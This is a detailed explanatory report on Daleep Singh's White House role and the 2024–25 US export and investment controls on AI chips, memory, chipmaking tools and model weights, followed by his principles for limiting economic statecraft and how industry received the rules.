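# Daleep Singh and US controls on AI chips for China, 2024–25

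## What was Daleep Singh's job, and what part did he have in chip policy?

Daleep Singh is an American economist who twice served President Joe Biden as deputy national security advisor for international economics, from 2021 to 2022 and from February 2024 to January 2025. He became known for his work on the sanctions that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. During his second term in the job, the administration issued three sets of rules on technology and China. On 28 October 2024 the Treasury Department restricted American investment in Chinese chip, quantum and AI firms (the outbound investment rule). On 2 December the Commerce Department limited sales of advanced memory and chipmaking tools (the December 2024 rules). On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, Commerce set worldwide conditions on exports of AI chips (the AI Diffusion Framework).

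Singh is associated with these rules because he held the White House post that deals with economic pressure on other countries and has talked publicly about chip controls, both in his last days in office and since. His role in the rules is much harder to establish. No known published account describes him drafting or announcing any of the three, and former officials who have given accounts of the chip controls credit other people.

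### From the trading floor to the White House

Singh's background is in financial markets. He spent most of his private-sector career on the trading floor at Goldman Sachs, according to his current employer, the asset manager PGIM. At the Treasury under President Obama, he worked on international affairs and then on financial markets and government debt. He later ran the markets group at the New York Fed, which carries out the Federal Reserve's market operations, and implemented most of the Fed's pandemic emergency programmes.

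Biden brought Singh into the White House in February 2021. He worked out of public view until Russia invaded Ukraine, when he became the public face of the American sanctions, according to American Kahani's *President Biden's Deputy National Security Advisor Daleep Singh to Take Extended Leave*. He left in 2022 for family reasons and joined PGIM that June as chief global economist. Mike Pyle, previously chief investment strategist at BlackRock, replaced him. Singh came back to the White House in February 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The International Side of Industrial Policy* (2024), and returned to PGIM in April 2025, after the administration ended.

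Singh's time outside government matters most to the chip question because he was working for an asset manager when the two rules that established the policy came out, in October 2022 and October 2023.

### What the office can and cannot do

The deputy national security advisor for international economics is a member of the president's staff. According to American Kahani's *Indian American Economist Daleep Singh, Biden's Architect of Russia Sanctions*, the holder answers to two White House bodies, the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and defence policy, and the National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy. Singh's official biography, on the website of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, described his job as coordinating "the administration's policymaking process" where economics meets national security. In practice, that means bringing the agencies together,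 finding out where they disagree and taking the choice to the cabinet and the president.

The post also involves diplomacy. Singh was Biden's "sherpa" for the G7 and G20, the official who prepares for summits on a leader's behalf. President Obama emphasized this side of the job when he described the work of an earlier holder, Caroline Atkinson, in the White House's *Statement by the President on the Selection of Adewale Adeyemo* (2015). He said she had represented him at the G7 and G20, coordinated the response to financial crises and worked with allies on targeted sanctions.

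Singh's biography on Bruegel's site lists supply chains, innovation policy, climate finance and "economic statecraft" among his subjects. The list does not name chips or export controls, but both fall under his definition of economic statecraft, which is the use of economic tools, punitive or positive, to reach a geopolitical goal. He counts export controls and investment restrictions among the punitive tools.

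Singh's job did not give him the power to make rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, makes the rules on export controls. It decides which goods need a licence (official permission for a particular sale to a particular buyer) and how its staff should treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial", staff refuse an application unless the applicant makes an unusually good case. The Treasury is responsible for the rules on outbound investment, which it wrote under an executive order that Biden signed in August 2023. In an interview recorded in January 2026 for Statecraft, a policy podcast, Singh listed which department holds which tool and argued for putting them all in one department.

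Still, White House staff can change the content of rules that BIS issues. In 2023 the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell China a chip roughly equivalent to one it was already selling there. Three other agencies and the White House blocked the proposal, according to former officials interviewed by the magazine The Wire China. So Singh may have influenced the chip rules even though he signed none of them.

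### The controls he came back to

An AI chip is a processor built to do many simple calculations at once, as training and running AI models requires. Developers connect thousands of them to train a large model. American companies design the best ones, and the machines that make them come from a few firms in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Biden's advisers saw that the government could use this concentration to hold China back.

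On 7 October 2022 BIS began to require licences, with a presumption of denial, for sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of advanced chipmaking equipment. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes two thresholds for chips. The first was 4,800 in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in US export rules. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with neighbouring chips. Nvidia's two flagships, the A100 and H100, exceeded both. Nvidia then slowed the connections on each, renamed them the A800 and H800, and kept selling to China.

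The October 2023 revision closed that route. BIS dropped the connection test and lowered the TPP at which a chip could be controlled from 4,800 to 1,600. It added a measure of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area, because a buyer can make up for small chips by using many of them if each is efficient. It also covered chips designed or marketed for data centres, and extended licence requirements to 43 more countries to stop Chinese firms from buying through third parties.

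The equipment controls also had a gap. A month before the revision, Huawei released a phone whose processor the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made at 7 nanometres, well beyond the 14/16-nanometre limit that the 2022 rule was meant to enforce. SMIC had used older machines, splitting each fine pattern into several coarser exposures. By the time Singh returned, four months after the revision, the government was already in the habit of fixing the controls each year.

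The administration called its approach "small yard, high fence", meaning that it would strictly control (the high fence) a small set of technologies (the small yard) and leave ordinary trade alone. Jake Sullivan, the national security advisor and Singh's superior, was still defending the phrase in October 2024, when he told an audience at the Brookings Institution that "the yard is small, and we're not looking to expand it needlessly" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

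It was never clear how small the yard was meant to be. In September 2022 Sullivan had also given up the older aim of staying a couple of chip generations ahead of China, and said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". That goal is hard to reconcile with a small yard, because a government that wants the largest possible lead has no obvious point at which to stop adding technologies to it. The 2023 revision of the controls covered some high-end gaming chips. One former senior official told the Carnegie Endowment (2026), for a history of Biden's China policy based on interviews with thirty-three former officials, that the phrase "small yard, high fence" meant "too many things to too many people, even within the administration."

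### Who drove the policy

Most of the people behind the controls were specialists in AI and security. Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University that had published proposals for restricting chip equipment. Chris McGuire came from a commission that Congress had set up to study AI and national security. All five had joined the administration by 2021, at the NSC or the White House science office. Sources told The Wire China that Chhabra, the NSC's senior director for technology, was a key architect of the policy and that Sullivan backed the group.

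Their case rested on a belief that AI capability grows steeply with computing power, so that a small restriction early on would have large effects later. By the summer of 2021, the Carnegie Endowment found, the NSC's Technology Directorate had set out its approach in an internal paper, which the cabinet-level Principals Committee approved. Then came more than a year of argument. The Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department sided with the NSC. The Treasury was the loudest opponent: Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, thought China would catch up anyway and that the United States would have more leverage over a China that still depended on American chips. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo leaned the same way. Biden took the NSC's side. (Adeyemo, as it happens, had held Singh's White House post under Obama, so the job does not seem to commit anyone to a hard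 line.)

Buchanan, by then the White House special advisor for AI, gave a similar account in December 2024. He said the 2022 controls came from a group that included himself, Chhabra and McGuire, and credited Sullivan and Biden with being willing to hear out "a bunch of tech folks" (CSIS transcript, *International AI Policy*, 2024).

Set against these events, Singh's time in office looks like this:

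| Date | Step | Who took it | Singh's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2021 | Internal technology strategy | NSC Principals Committee | Deputy national security advisor |
| October 2022 | First AI chip controls | BIS | At PGIM |
| August 2023 | Executive order on outbound investment | Biden | At PGIM |
| October 2023 | Tighter chip controls | BIS | At PGIM |
| October 2024 | Outbound investment rule | Treasury | Deputy national security advisor |
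| December 2024 | December 2024 rules | BIS | Deputy national security advisor |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Framework | BIS | Deputy national security advisor |

### Singh's own part

The published histories do not mention Singh himself, but they do mention what was probably his staff. The Carnegie Endowment reported that McGuire and Chhabra worked with "the NSC international economics team" to find the chokepoints in the chip supply chain and the legal means of using them. Singh was the deputy advisor for international economics while that plan took shape, and Peter Harrell was senior director for the same subject. People who reported to Singh therefore probably helped prepare the 2022 controls, but it is not known whether he was personally involved.

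Singh is also connected to chip policy through the US response to Russia. The China plan relied on the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. At a Christmas party in 2021, according to The Wire China, Sullivan asked why the United States should not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. Two months later, the United States used the same rule in response to the invasion, alongside financial sanctions that Singh had helped design. He probably knew about the China plan by then, but this is a guess, and it would not mean that he helped shape the plan.

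The lack of references to Singh may not mean much for the first term. The Carnegie Endowment thanks Harrell, Chhabra, McGuire, Adeyemo and Sullivan in its acknowledgements, but not Singh, and histories based on interviews tend to favour the people who gave them.

Singh's absence from the coverage is more telling for his second term, because officials had to explain the rules publicly. When BIS announced the December 2024 rules, Raimondo spoke for the Commerce Department, as MeriTalk reported, and Sullivan spoke for the White House, according to VOA's *US to block sale of cutting-edge, chip-making equipment to China*. When the Framework followed in January, The Week's *Will Biden's AI rules keep the genie in the bottle?* again quoted Sullivan, this time on American leadership in AI. Among less senior officials, McGuire has told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on technology and China, that he was analysing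 AI chips at the NSC in 2024, and The Wire China identified Michael Horowitz, a Defense Department official, as having worked on the Framework.

Singh's public work in those months was mostly on subjects other than chips. Lenain (2024), in *'We are going to get to the finish line on Russia's reserves'*, reported that in September 2024 he was promising to finish a deal on Russia's frozen reserves. The American Presidency Project's archive of White House statements includes his statements on sanctions and the principles of economic statecraft from around the turn of the year. His first big speech after returning, in April 2024, dealt mainly with development lending, poor countries' debts and Chinese overproduction. It had only about a sentence on technology controls, in which Singh (2024), in *2024 Global Development Forum*, said that the risks of "unconstrained technology diffusion for commercial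 purposes" had come into sharp focus.

Singh may well have had a say in the chip rules, since a coordinator works in private, but his title alone doesn't show that he did. His involvement is most likely in the outbound investment rule, which came from his old department and concerned the movement of capital. Buchanan, the president's AI advisor, said in the same December 2024 talk that the rule on high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that feeds an AI chip, was "not a regulation I worked on." Singh, as deputy for international economics, could also have had no part in a major chip rule.

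Singh has made two remarks that bear on his own involvement, both in the first person plural. On 16 January 2025, in a speech that the Atlantic Council published as *Daleep Singh outlines five principles*, he said that the limits he wanted on restrictive tools had already shaped the "small yard and high fence" thinking behind what he called "our export controls and our investment restrictions". He added that the administration had applied such limits "often in ways that have never been made public". A year later he told Statecraft that "we were debating in the Biden years" where to settle between reducing the risks of trade with China and ending it. Taken at face value, the second remark means he took part in the argument between the Treasury, where he had previously worked, and the NSC, where he worked at the time. He did not say which side he took.

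## What did the three sets of rules restrict, and how did they work?

Each set of rules restricted a different way for China to get advanced AI. The outbound investment rule covered American money and the help that comes with it. The December 2024 rules covered the memory and machines that Chinese firms needed to make their own AI chips. The AI Diffusion Framework covered finished chips, which could reach China through other countries, and the weights of the most powerful closed models.

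### The outbound investment rule

The United States has long screened incoming foreign investment, but it had no general system for outgoing investment until Biden signed Executive Order 14105 on 9 August 2023. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody's guide *U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program* (2024), the Treasury published an early outline that month, proposed a full rule in July 2024 and issued the final rule on 28 October. The final rule took effect on 2 January 2025 and applied to China, including Hong Kong and Macau.

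The order covered not only American investors' money but also the contacts, management advice and introductions to other investors they bring, which can help a young chip or AI firm succeed. The Treasury limited the rule to semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. Mondaq's *Outbound Investment Rule Finalized by Treasury* describes these technologies as core to the next generation of military, cybersecurity, surveillance and intelligence applications, and notes that the Treasury could have written a broader rule.

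The outbound investment rule bans some deals and requires investors to notify the Treasury of others, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Long-Awaited U.S. Outbound Investment Regime Published, Will Become Effective January 2, 2025* (2024). Investors have to look into what the Chinese firm does, decide which category the deal falls into, and report a notifiable deal within 30 days of completing it. The Treasury doesn't approve deals one by one. A new Office of Global Transactions runs the programme, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *Treasury Department Issues Final Rule Creating U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program* (2024).

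For semiconductors, the ban covers investments in firms that make advanced chips, the tools for producing them or the software for designing them. Investments in firms that design or make less advanced chips need only a notice. The rule bans every quantum technology deal it covers.

For AI, the category depends on how much computing a firm used to train its model, measured in operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication):

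| Training computation | Treatment of the deal |
|---|---|
| More than 10^25 operations | Banned |
| More than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Banned |
| More than 10^23 operations | Notice required |

Running at about 40 per cent of their peak speed, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take roughly a month to perform 10^25 operations. A hundred of them would reach 10^23 in the same time, so the notice requirement extends to developers with fairly modest computing power. Whatever a model's size, the ban also applies if it is intended for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, and investors must give notice if it is intended for uses such as cybersecurity or controlling robots.

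The exceptions are broad. Americans may still buy publicly traded shares, and funds that hold them. They may put up to $2 million into a foreign fund as a passive partner, or more if the fund promises in writing not to use their money for a banned deal. They may buy out a firm's Chinese owners completely, and they may honour commitments that were binding before 2 January 2025. Most of these exceptions fit the order's reasoning, since someone who buys shares on a stock exchange gives the company no advice or introductions.

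### High-bandwidth memory and the December 2024 rules

In *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the December package as a way to "further impair" China's ability to make advanced chips for weapons and AI. One of the package's two rules controlled memory, tools and software. The other added companies to the Entity List, the government's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods.

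The memory control applies most directly to AI. A processor can only calculate as fast as numbers reach it from memory, and large AI models must move enormous amounts of data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) speeds up this transfer by stacking memory chips vertically, connecting them with wires that run through the stack, and placing the stack right beside the processor. The main rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), explains that faster processors waste some of their power unless memory capacity and speed increase to match. It adds that China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM.

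Earlier controls had missed HBM for two reasons. The AI chip controls were based on computing power, and a memory stack does almost no computing. The controls on memory factories defined an advanced memory chip as one with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. Half-pitch measures how finely a factory can pattern a chip, but a factory could fit far more memory into the same area without reaching that limit, by stacking layers or arranging the cells more compactly.

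BIS therefore changed the definition for factories. Memory now counted as advanced if each cell took up less than 0.0019 square micrometres, or if the chip or stack held more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. BIS also began to control HBM itself, based on its memory bandwidth density. This is the amount of data a stack can move each second, divided by its area. The limit was 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack that moved 300 gigabytes a second and covered 100 square millimetres would have a density of 3, so it would need a licence for export to China.

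If BIS had capped the speed of each stack, a chip designer could have avoided the limit by replacing one fast stack with two smaller ones at half the speed, at little extra cost. Dividing speed by area removes the benefit of doing this, because each smaller stack still has a density of 3. The performance-density test that BIS added for processors in 2023 works in the same way. The HBM threshold was also low enough to cover every stack in production at the time.

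The control applied only to HBM sold on its own. Once a manufacturer packaged the memory with a processor, the ordinary AI chip limits applied to the combined product. Chinese designers could no longer freely import HBM to put beside their own processors, but Chinese customers could still buy foreign AI chips with HBM attached if the processors were weak enough to export. BIS also allowed US and allied companies to send less dense HBM, below 3.3 on the same measure, to packaging plants in China under strict conditions. In some cases the sender had to compare the number of stacks sent with the number returned, and resolve or report any discrepancy above 1 per cent.

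### How the rules applied to foreign factories

Two of the three main producers of HBM, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. The United States can use a foreign direct product rule to restrict what they sell to China. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Semiconductor Production* (2024), an item can come under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if a plant produced it using equipment that is itself such a product. A rule of this kind already existed for AI chips, and BIS extended it to HBM.

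BIS then created two more rules for chipmaking tools. One covered a set of highly advanced tools sent to any customer in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The other covered a longer list of tools and parts, but only when the deal involved a company whose Entity List entry BIS had marked with "Footnote 5".

The reach of both rules came largely from the chips inside modern chipmaking tools. BIS had concluded from supply-chain data that factories everywhere use American equipment to make those chips. It told exporters to presume that any listed tool containing even one chip was covered, and to resolve the question before selling. For tools containing an American-made chip, BIS also removed the usual allowance for foreign goods with only a small share of American content.

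That would have affected the toolmakers of close allies, so BIS exempted shipments from a list of countries that included Japan and the Netherlands, home to Tokyo Electron and ASML. BIS said these governments belong to international export-control groups and have the power to control the key tools themselves. The exemption did not cover Chinese-owned firms based in those countries. A Dutch or Japanese company could also still need a licence for some tools if it shipped them to a Footnote 5 company from a third country such as Malaysia. South Korea and Taiwan were not on the list, although a country that adopted equivalent controls could become exempt from the rule on advanced tools.

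In practice, the exemption left much of the decision to the Dutch and Japanese governments. The United States could threaten to control a Dutch machine directly, but it had chosen to rely on the Dutch government to control most direct sales.

### The added tools, software and companies

Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) lists 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software in the new controls. Some of the equipment is for making HBM, such as machines that etch the narrow vertical holes for a stack's wiring. BIS was trying to stop China from buying HBM and learning to produce it.

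Other controls targeted the method SMIC had used to make Huawei's 7-nanometre processor on older machines. This method splits a fine pattern into several exposures, each of which must line up almost perfectly with the last. BIS controlled equipment for measuring that alignment, and software for splitting the patterns and correcting the distortions that older machines introduce. It also clarified that a software licence key needs the same export permission as the program it unlocks, so a company newly added to the Entity List could not renew a subscription without permission.

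BIS divided the equipment into two groups. Exporters needed a licence to send tools useful only for advanced chips anywhere in China. For tools that older factories also use, they needed a licence only to supply certain companies or for certain purposes. This division was meant to keep the controls narrow, but it made the rules long and hard to follow. BIS acknowledged that "calibrated controls by their nature tend to be more complex than broader controls".

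Exporters could not always tell which factories made advanced chips, so they had asked the government to name them. The accompanying list was partly meant to do this. BIS added 140 entities, most of them in China, including chip factories and toolmakers. According to Morgan Lewis, nine of the new entries and seven existing ones were placed under the stricter Footnote 5 rules. One listed factory could still obtain older equipment without a separate licence, if the exporter gave 45 days' notice and confirmed each year that the factory was not using it to make advanced chips.

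The package took effect on 2 December 2024, although companies had until 31 December to comply with most of it.

### Worldwide licences under the AI Diffusion Framework

The earlier chip controls focused on China and on countries through which chips might reach it. The Framework of 13 January 2025 required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but exempted most of the trade that the administration considered safe.

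The White House fact sheet that accompanied the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), described it as a way both to stop smuggling and close other loopholes and to make sure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Sullivan said that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries. That goal might require a limit on how many chips Switzerland can buy, which keeping chips from China doesn't by itself require.

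The rule divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 partners could buy unlimited quantities of chips, subject to some paperwork. Ten of the partners belonged to the European Union: France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The other eight were Britain, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. For Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, BIS would presume that it should refuse a licence. Almost everyone else, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel and India, faced quotas.

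The restrictions on an office depended on where its parent company was headquartered as well as where the office was. The German office of a Chinese firm still counted as Chinese, and the French office of an Indian firm did not get the French exemption.

### Counting chips

BIS set the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800.

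The AI Diffusion Rule let a buyer outside the embargoed countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to the text reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). That is about 1,700 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. BIS counted the total against the buyer's ultimate parent company, so a large firm could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. The White House said the overwhelming majority of chip orders were below this level, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations.

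Larger orders to the middle group needed a licence, which BIS would grant by default until the country reached its quota. Each country's quota for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP, or 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. BIS would refuse licences beyond that. A government could get up to double the quota by signing an agreement with the United States on matters such as export controls and technology security.

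| Limit | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's small orders, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country, 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One country with a government agreement | 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| One national data-centre operator, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One national data-centre operator, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Because the quotas were measured in computing power, they would have allowed fewer chips as chips became more powerful. A country buying a model twice as powerful as the H100 could have bought only 25,000 of them.

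### The two data-centre authorisations

The country quotas were less restrictive than they looked. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirmed that chips sent to authorised data-centre operators would not count against them. Small orders did not count either.

A company with its headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 partner countries could apply to become a "universal" operator. One approval would let it build data centres in any country outside the embargoed group. It could place no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the United States and the partner countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

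An American cloud company with computing power equal to a million H100s would have to keep the equivalent of at least 500,000 in the United States. It could place up to 250,000 outside the partner group, with at most 70,000 in any one country. That 70,000 is more than the host country's entire ordinary quota, and a second American company could add its own allowance. The Framework therefore gave governments in the middle group a strong reason to rent computing from large American firms instead of buying chips themselves.

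Companies from the middle group could apply for "national" status, which covered one country at a time. In AGORA's copy of the rule, each company with this status has an allowance that rises from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027, equivalent to about 320,000 H100s.

The conditions required both kinds of operator to vet staff, report their chips to BIS twice a year, guard their buildings around the clock or install intrusion alarms, and keep the main servers in windowless rooms. They also had to remove Chinese-made advanced AI chips from their supply chains. National operators had to explain how they would prove that their chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals between the chips and secure servers nearby. Foreign operators also had to follow the outbound investment rule as though they were American investors.

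### Controls on model weights

Chips matter to AI policy mostly because of the models people can train on them, and a finished model is much easier to move than a data centre. Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it.

The Framework made these weights subject to export controls, starting with closed models (whose developers keep the weights private) trained with at least 10^26 operations. That is ten times the level at which the outbound investment rule bans a deal. Ten thousand H100s running at the same 40 per cent of peak speed would take about ten months to reach the Framework's threshold. Companies from the United States and the 18 partners could still store and use their own models in most countries if they met security standards. By default, BIS would refuse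 a licence to send the weights to companies from anywhere else. Another foreign direct product rule covered weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology.

BIS left out models whose weights anyone can download. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best of these open models, even if its training had used more than 10^26 operations. The capability threshold for the control would therefore rise whenever a developer, Chinese or otherwise, released a stronger open model. The exemption made sense because restricting a closed model achieves little if a better one is free online, but it also made the control depend on decisions by developers BIS could not direct.

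Authorised data-centre operators faced a related limit on renting out their chips. Without permission from BIS, they could not train a controlled model outside the partner countries, or for a customer headquartered outside them. They could let foreign customers use a finished model, and could fine-tune one (train it further for a particular purpose) if this took no more than a quarter of the original training computation.

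According to FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. By then the Trump administration had announced that it would withdraw the rule and had told officials not to enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records.

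## What limits did Singh want on economic weapons, and did the chip rules respect them?

Three days after BIS published the AI Diffusion Framework, Singh gave his last speech as a government official, at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. He said the United States urgently needed principles to limit its use of restrictive tools, his term for sanctions, tariffs, export controls and investment restrictions. He called American restrictions on technology "narrow and targeted" in passing, but did not name any of the three sets of rules.

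He had been making the argument for nearly two years. In February 2023, while out of government, he told a Senate committee what he had learned from the Russia sanctions (*Statement by Daleep Singh*, 2023). That November he told a Japanese research institute that economic officials needed a doctrine for using their powers, as armies had for using force. He said it should include a code of conduct that officials would swear to uphold, according to RIETI's *An Overview of Economic Security (4)* (2023). His Atlantic Council essay of 22 February 2024, *Forging a positive vision of economic statecraft*, called for "principles, rules, and a code of conduct", as quoted in War on the Rocks' *Operationalizing a Doctrine for U.S. Economic Statecraft*.

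Back in the White House, Singh repeatedly argued that economic punishment had to be balanced with positive measures. "We cannot restrict our way into prosperity," he said at CSIS in April 2024. He had just defended new measures to protect American steel and aluminium, so he was not ruling out restrictions, and he was not talking about chips. In May he said it "would feel good" to use maximum economic force all the time and ignore the side effects, but that this would be poor strategy, according to Axios' *What a Biden 2.0 economic warfare playbook might look like* (2024). In New York that September, he said that the tools that break economic links, including export controls, "don't win hearts and minds". According to the Atlantic Council's transcript of that conversation, he called for more loans, investment and debt relief for countries that had not picked a side.

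### Why he expected restrictive tools to spread

Singh expected governments to use these tools more, whatever he said about them. In his farewell speech, he gave three causes. Nuclear powers have strong reasons not to fight each other directly, so they compete through trade, technology and energy. The world economy is still closely connected, which leaves plenty of links for a government to cut or threaten to cut. The pandemic and other shocks have made governments willing to pay more for safer supply chains. According to the prepared text, the White House's *Remarks on U.S. Principles of Economic Statecraft* (2025), the number of people and organisations under sanctions has grown about tenfold since 2000, and trade restrictions have tripled in five years.

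Kimberly Donovan, who interviewed Singh after the speech, pointed out that Treasury Secretary Jack Lew had warned against overusing sanctions in 2016 and that the United States had then used more of them. She asked why restraint was so hard. Singh said he didn't know, but offered four possible reasons, according to the Atlantic Council's transcript. Sanctions fill the gap between going to war and only complaining. Their political benefits come at once, while their worst harms come years later. A president can usually impose them without Congress, whereas foreign investment and debt relief need taxpayers' money. And a country that holds back when others don't is at a disadvantage, which Singh compared to bringing "a plastic knife to a gunfight".

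All four seem to apply to chip controls at least as well as to sanctions. BIS can issue a control without a vote, and if the control helps a Chinese competitor grow, the effect may not show for years.

Singh expected more restrictions on chips. He told Donovan that AI, advanced semiconductors, biotechnology and quantum technology could each change which countries are strongest militarily, so it was no surprise that governments were letting less technology cross borders. In November 2023, a former Japanese trade official had asked him whether the "small yard" of restricted technologies would keep getting bigger. According to RIETI's summary, he answered that the yard would probably get wider and the fence higher, but little more than a year later he was calling the restrictions narrow.

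### What it would cost

Singh worried first that other countries would hedge, looking for ways to depend less on the United States if they saw its measures as arbitrary. His main example was a Chinese-backed system for moving money across borders without using American banks. He said its volumes were small by the standards of world finance but already large enough to handle a significant share of Russia's purchases of Chinese goods with military uses. But in May 2024, Chik reported in *US security concerns justify continuing sanctions against Russia over war*, Singh rejected the criticism that American sanctions and export controls had caused Russia's turn towards China. He attributed the shift mainly to the Kremlin's decision to invade and Beijing's choice to help.

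China could also retaliate. It accounts for almost a third of the world's manufacturing and dominates the supply of goods from batteries to drug ingredients. Singh still believed no country was too big to sanction, but he told Donovan that anyone who analyzed the question carefully would find "no knockout blow" against China without side effects that Western democracies might refuse to accept.

### Five principles and three proposals

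Singh intended his principles to keep American economic tools effective for when they mattered most, prevent a cycle of retaliation, and update the rules of the international economy.

| Principle | What it asks of policymakers |
|---|---|
| Use sanctions sparingly, for clear and achievable objectives | State the objective first, explain how the measure should work, review it later, and tell the target which behaviour led to the penalty |
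| Match the force of a measure to its impact, spillovers and uncertainties | Estimate the harm to others, the target's chance of finding substitutes, and America's own exposure |
| Consider the effect on the target's decisions | Combine economic analysis with political intelligence about the people who decide |
| Coordinate as fully as possible | Act with allies, and explain measures to companies, regulators and central banks |
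| Stay flexible | Prepare ways to tighten or loosen a measure, and admit mistakes |

The first principle, as worded, covers only sanctions, while the other four cover restrictive measures in general. Singh does not seem to have considered the difference important, since he went on to credit all five with shaping the export controls.

He also made three proposals for institutions. The government should consider giving economic security a cabinet-level home, as Japan did in 2021, because too many agencies held separate tools with no common measure of success. It should pay for better analysis, including simulations of long economic conflicts. He noted that the Treasury office that runs sanctions was still using computer systems from the 1970s. And it should start talks on when and how countries may use these tools, first with allies, then non-aligned countries and eventually adversaries. He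 compared the aim to the Geneva Conventions, which limit conduct in war.

### The claim about export controls

Singh gave no example involving chips to back his claim that the principles had shaped the export controls, but he did give one involving Russian oil. He told Donovan that in 2022 the administration avoided hitting Russia's oil exports directly because supplies were tight, and a jump in prices could have hurt poor countries while raising Putin's income. By January 2025 oil was plentiful, so the administration sanctioned two of Russia's four largest producers and 183 ships. His explanation covered the objective, the spillover and the change in conditions that led the administration to act later. Donovan did not ask him for a similar account of the Framework.

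The evidence he offered for "narrow and targeted", in a footnote to the White House text, is weak. The footnote cites a speech Sullivan gave in April 2023, before any of the three sets of rules existed, and an official figure that 95 per cent of items exported from the United States need no licence. That figure covers all US exports, so it would hardly change if BIS banned every sale of an AI chip.

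The reception of the rules is a better test, although much of it came from people with money at stake.

### Companies and allies

On 20 December 2024 five industry associations wrote to Sullivan and to Biden's chief of staff, Jeffrey Zients, about the coming Framework, which they knew about from reports. They did not address or copy Singh. In the letter, SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), they complained of a "lack of meaningful and substantive stakeholder engagement". They understood that the government had classed the rule as not economically significant. They said public participation becomes necessary at a threshold of $200 million, and the AI industry was worth many times that.

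They also predicted that caps on each country would send buyers in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East to Chinese suppliers. They doubted that exporters could track the caps, since exporters would have to add up sales around the world, including those of foreign competitors. They also doubted that BIS had the staff to run a worldwide licensing system.

Individual companies were angrier. Ken Glueck, a vice-president at the software and cloud company Oracle, wrote on 5 January that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80 per cent and hand it to China. Nvidia's Ned Finkle called the rule a "regulatory morass" and appealed to the incoming president, Donald Trump, according to Breaking Defense's *White House tries to tighten AI export controls amidst industry outrage*. Glueck was evidently working from a draft, and his 80 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with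 the final rule, which let 18 partners and the United States itself buy without limit.

The industry's complaint about consultation, however, doesn't depend on sales forecasts. It closely matches Singh's fourth principle, which says that companies do much of the work of enforcing export controls and that the government owes them "clarity and coordination" in return.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo replied that the public would have 120 days to comment, which she called "very long", and that she hoped the next administration would make full use of that time. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor and former senior Pentagon official under Biden, told Breaking Defense he understood that the administration had lengthened the period because of industry's concerns. The longer period was a concession, but BIS had already issued the rule, and the 120 days would end at about the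 time most companies had to comply.

By contrast, the Treasury, Singh's old department, gave investors two chances to object to its outbound investment rule before the rule took effect. On this point, that rule fits Singh's principles much better than the Framework does.

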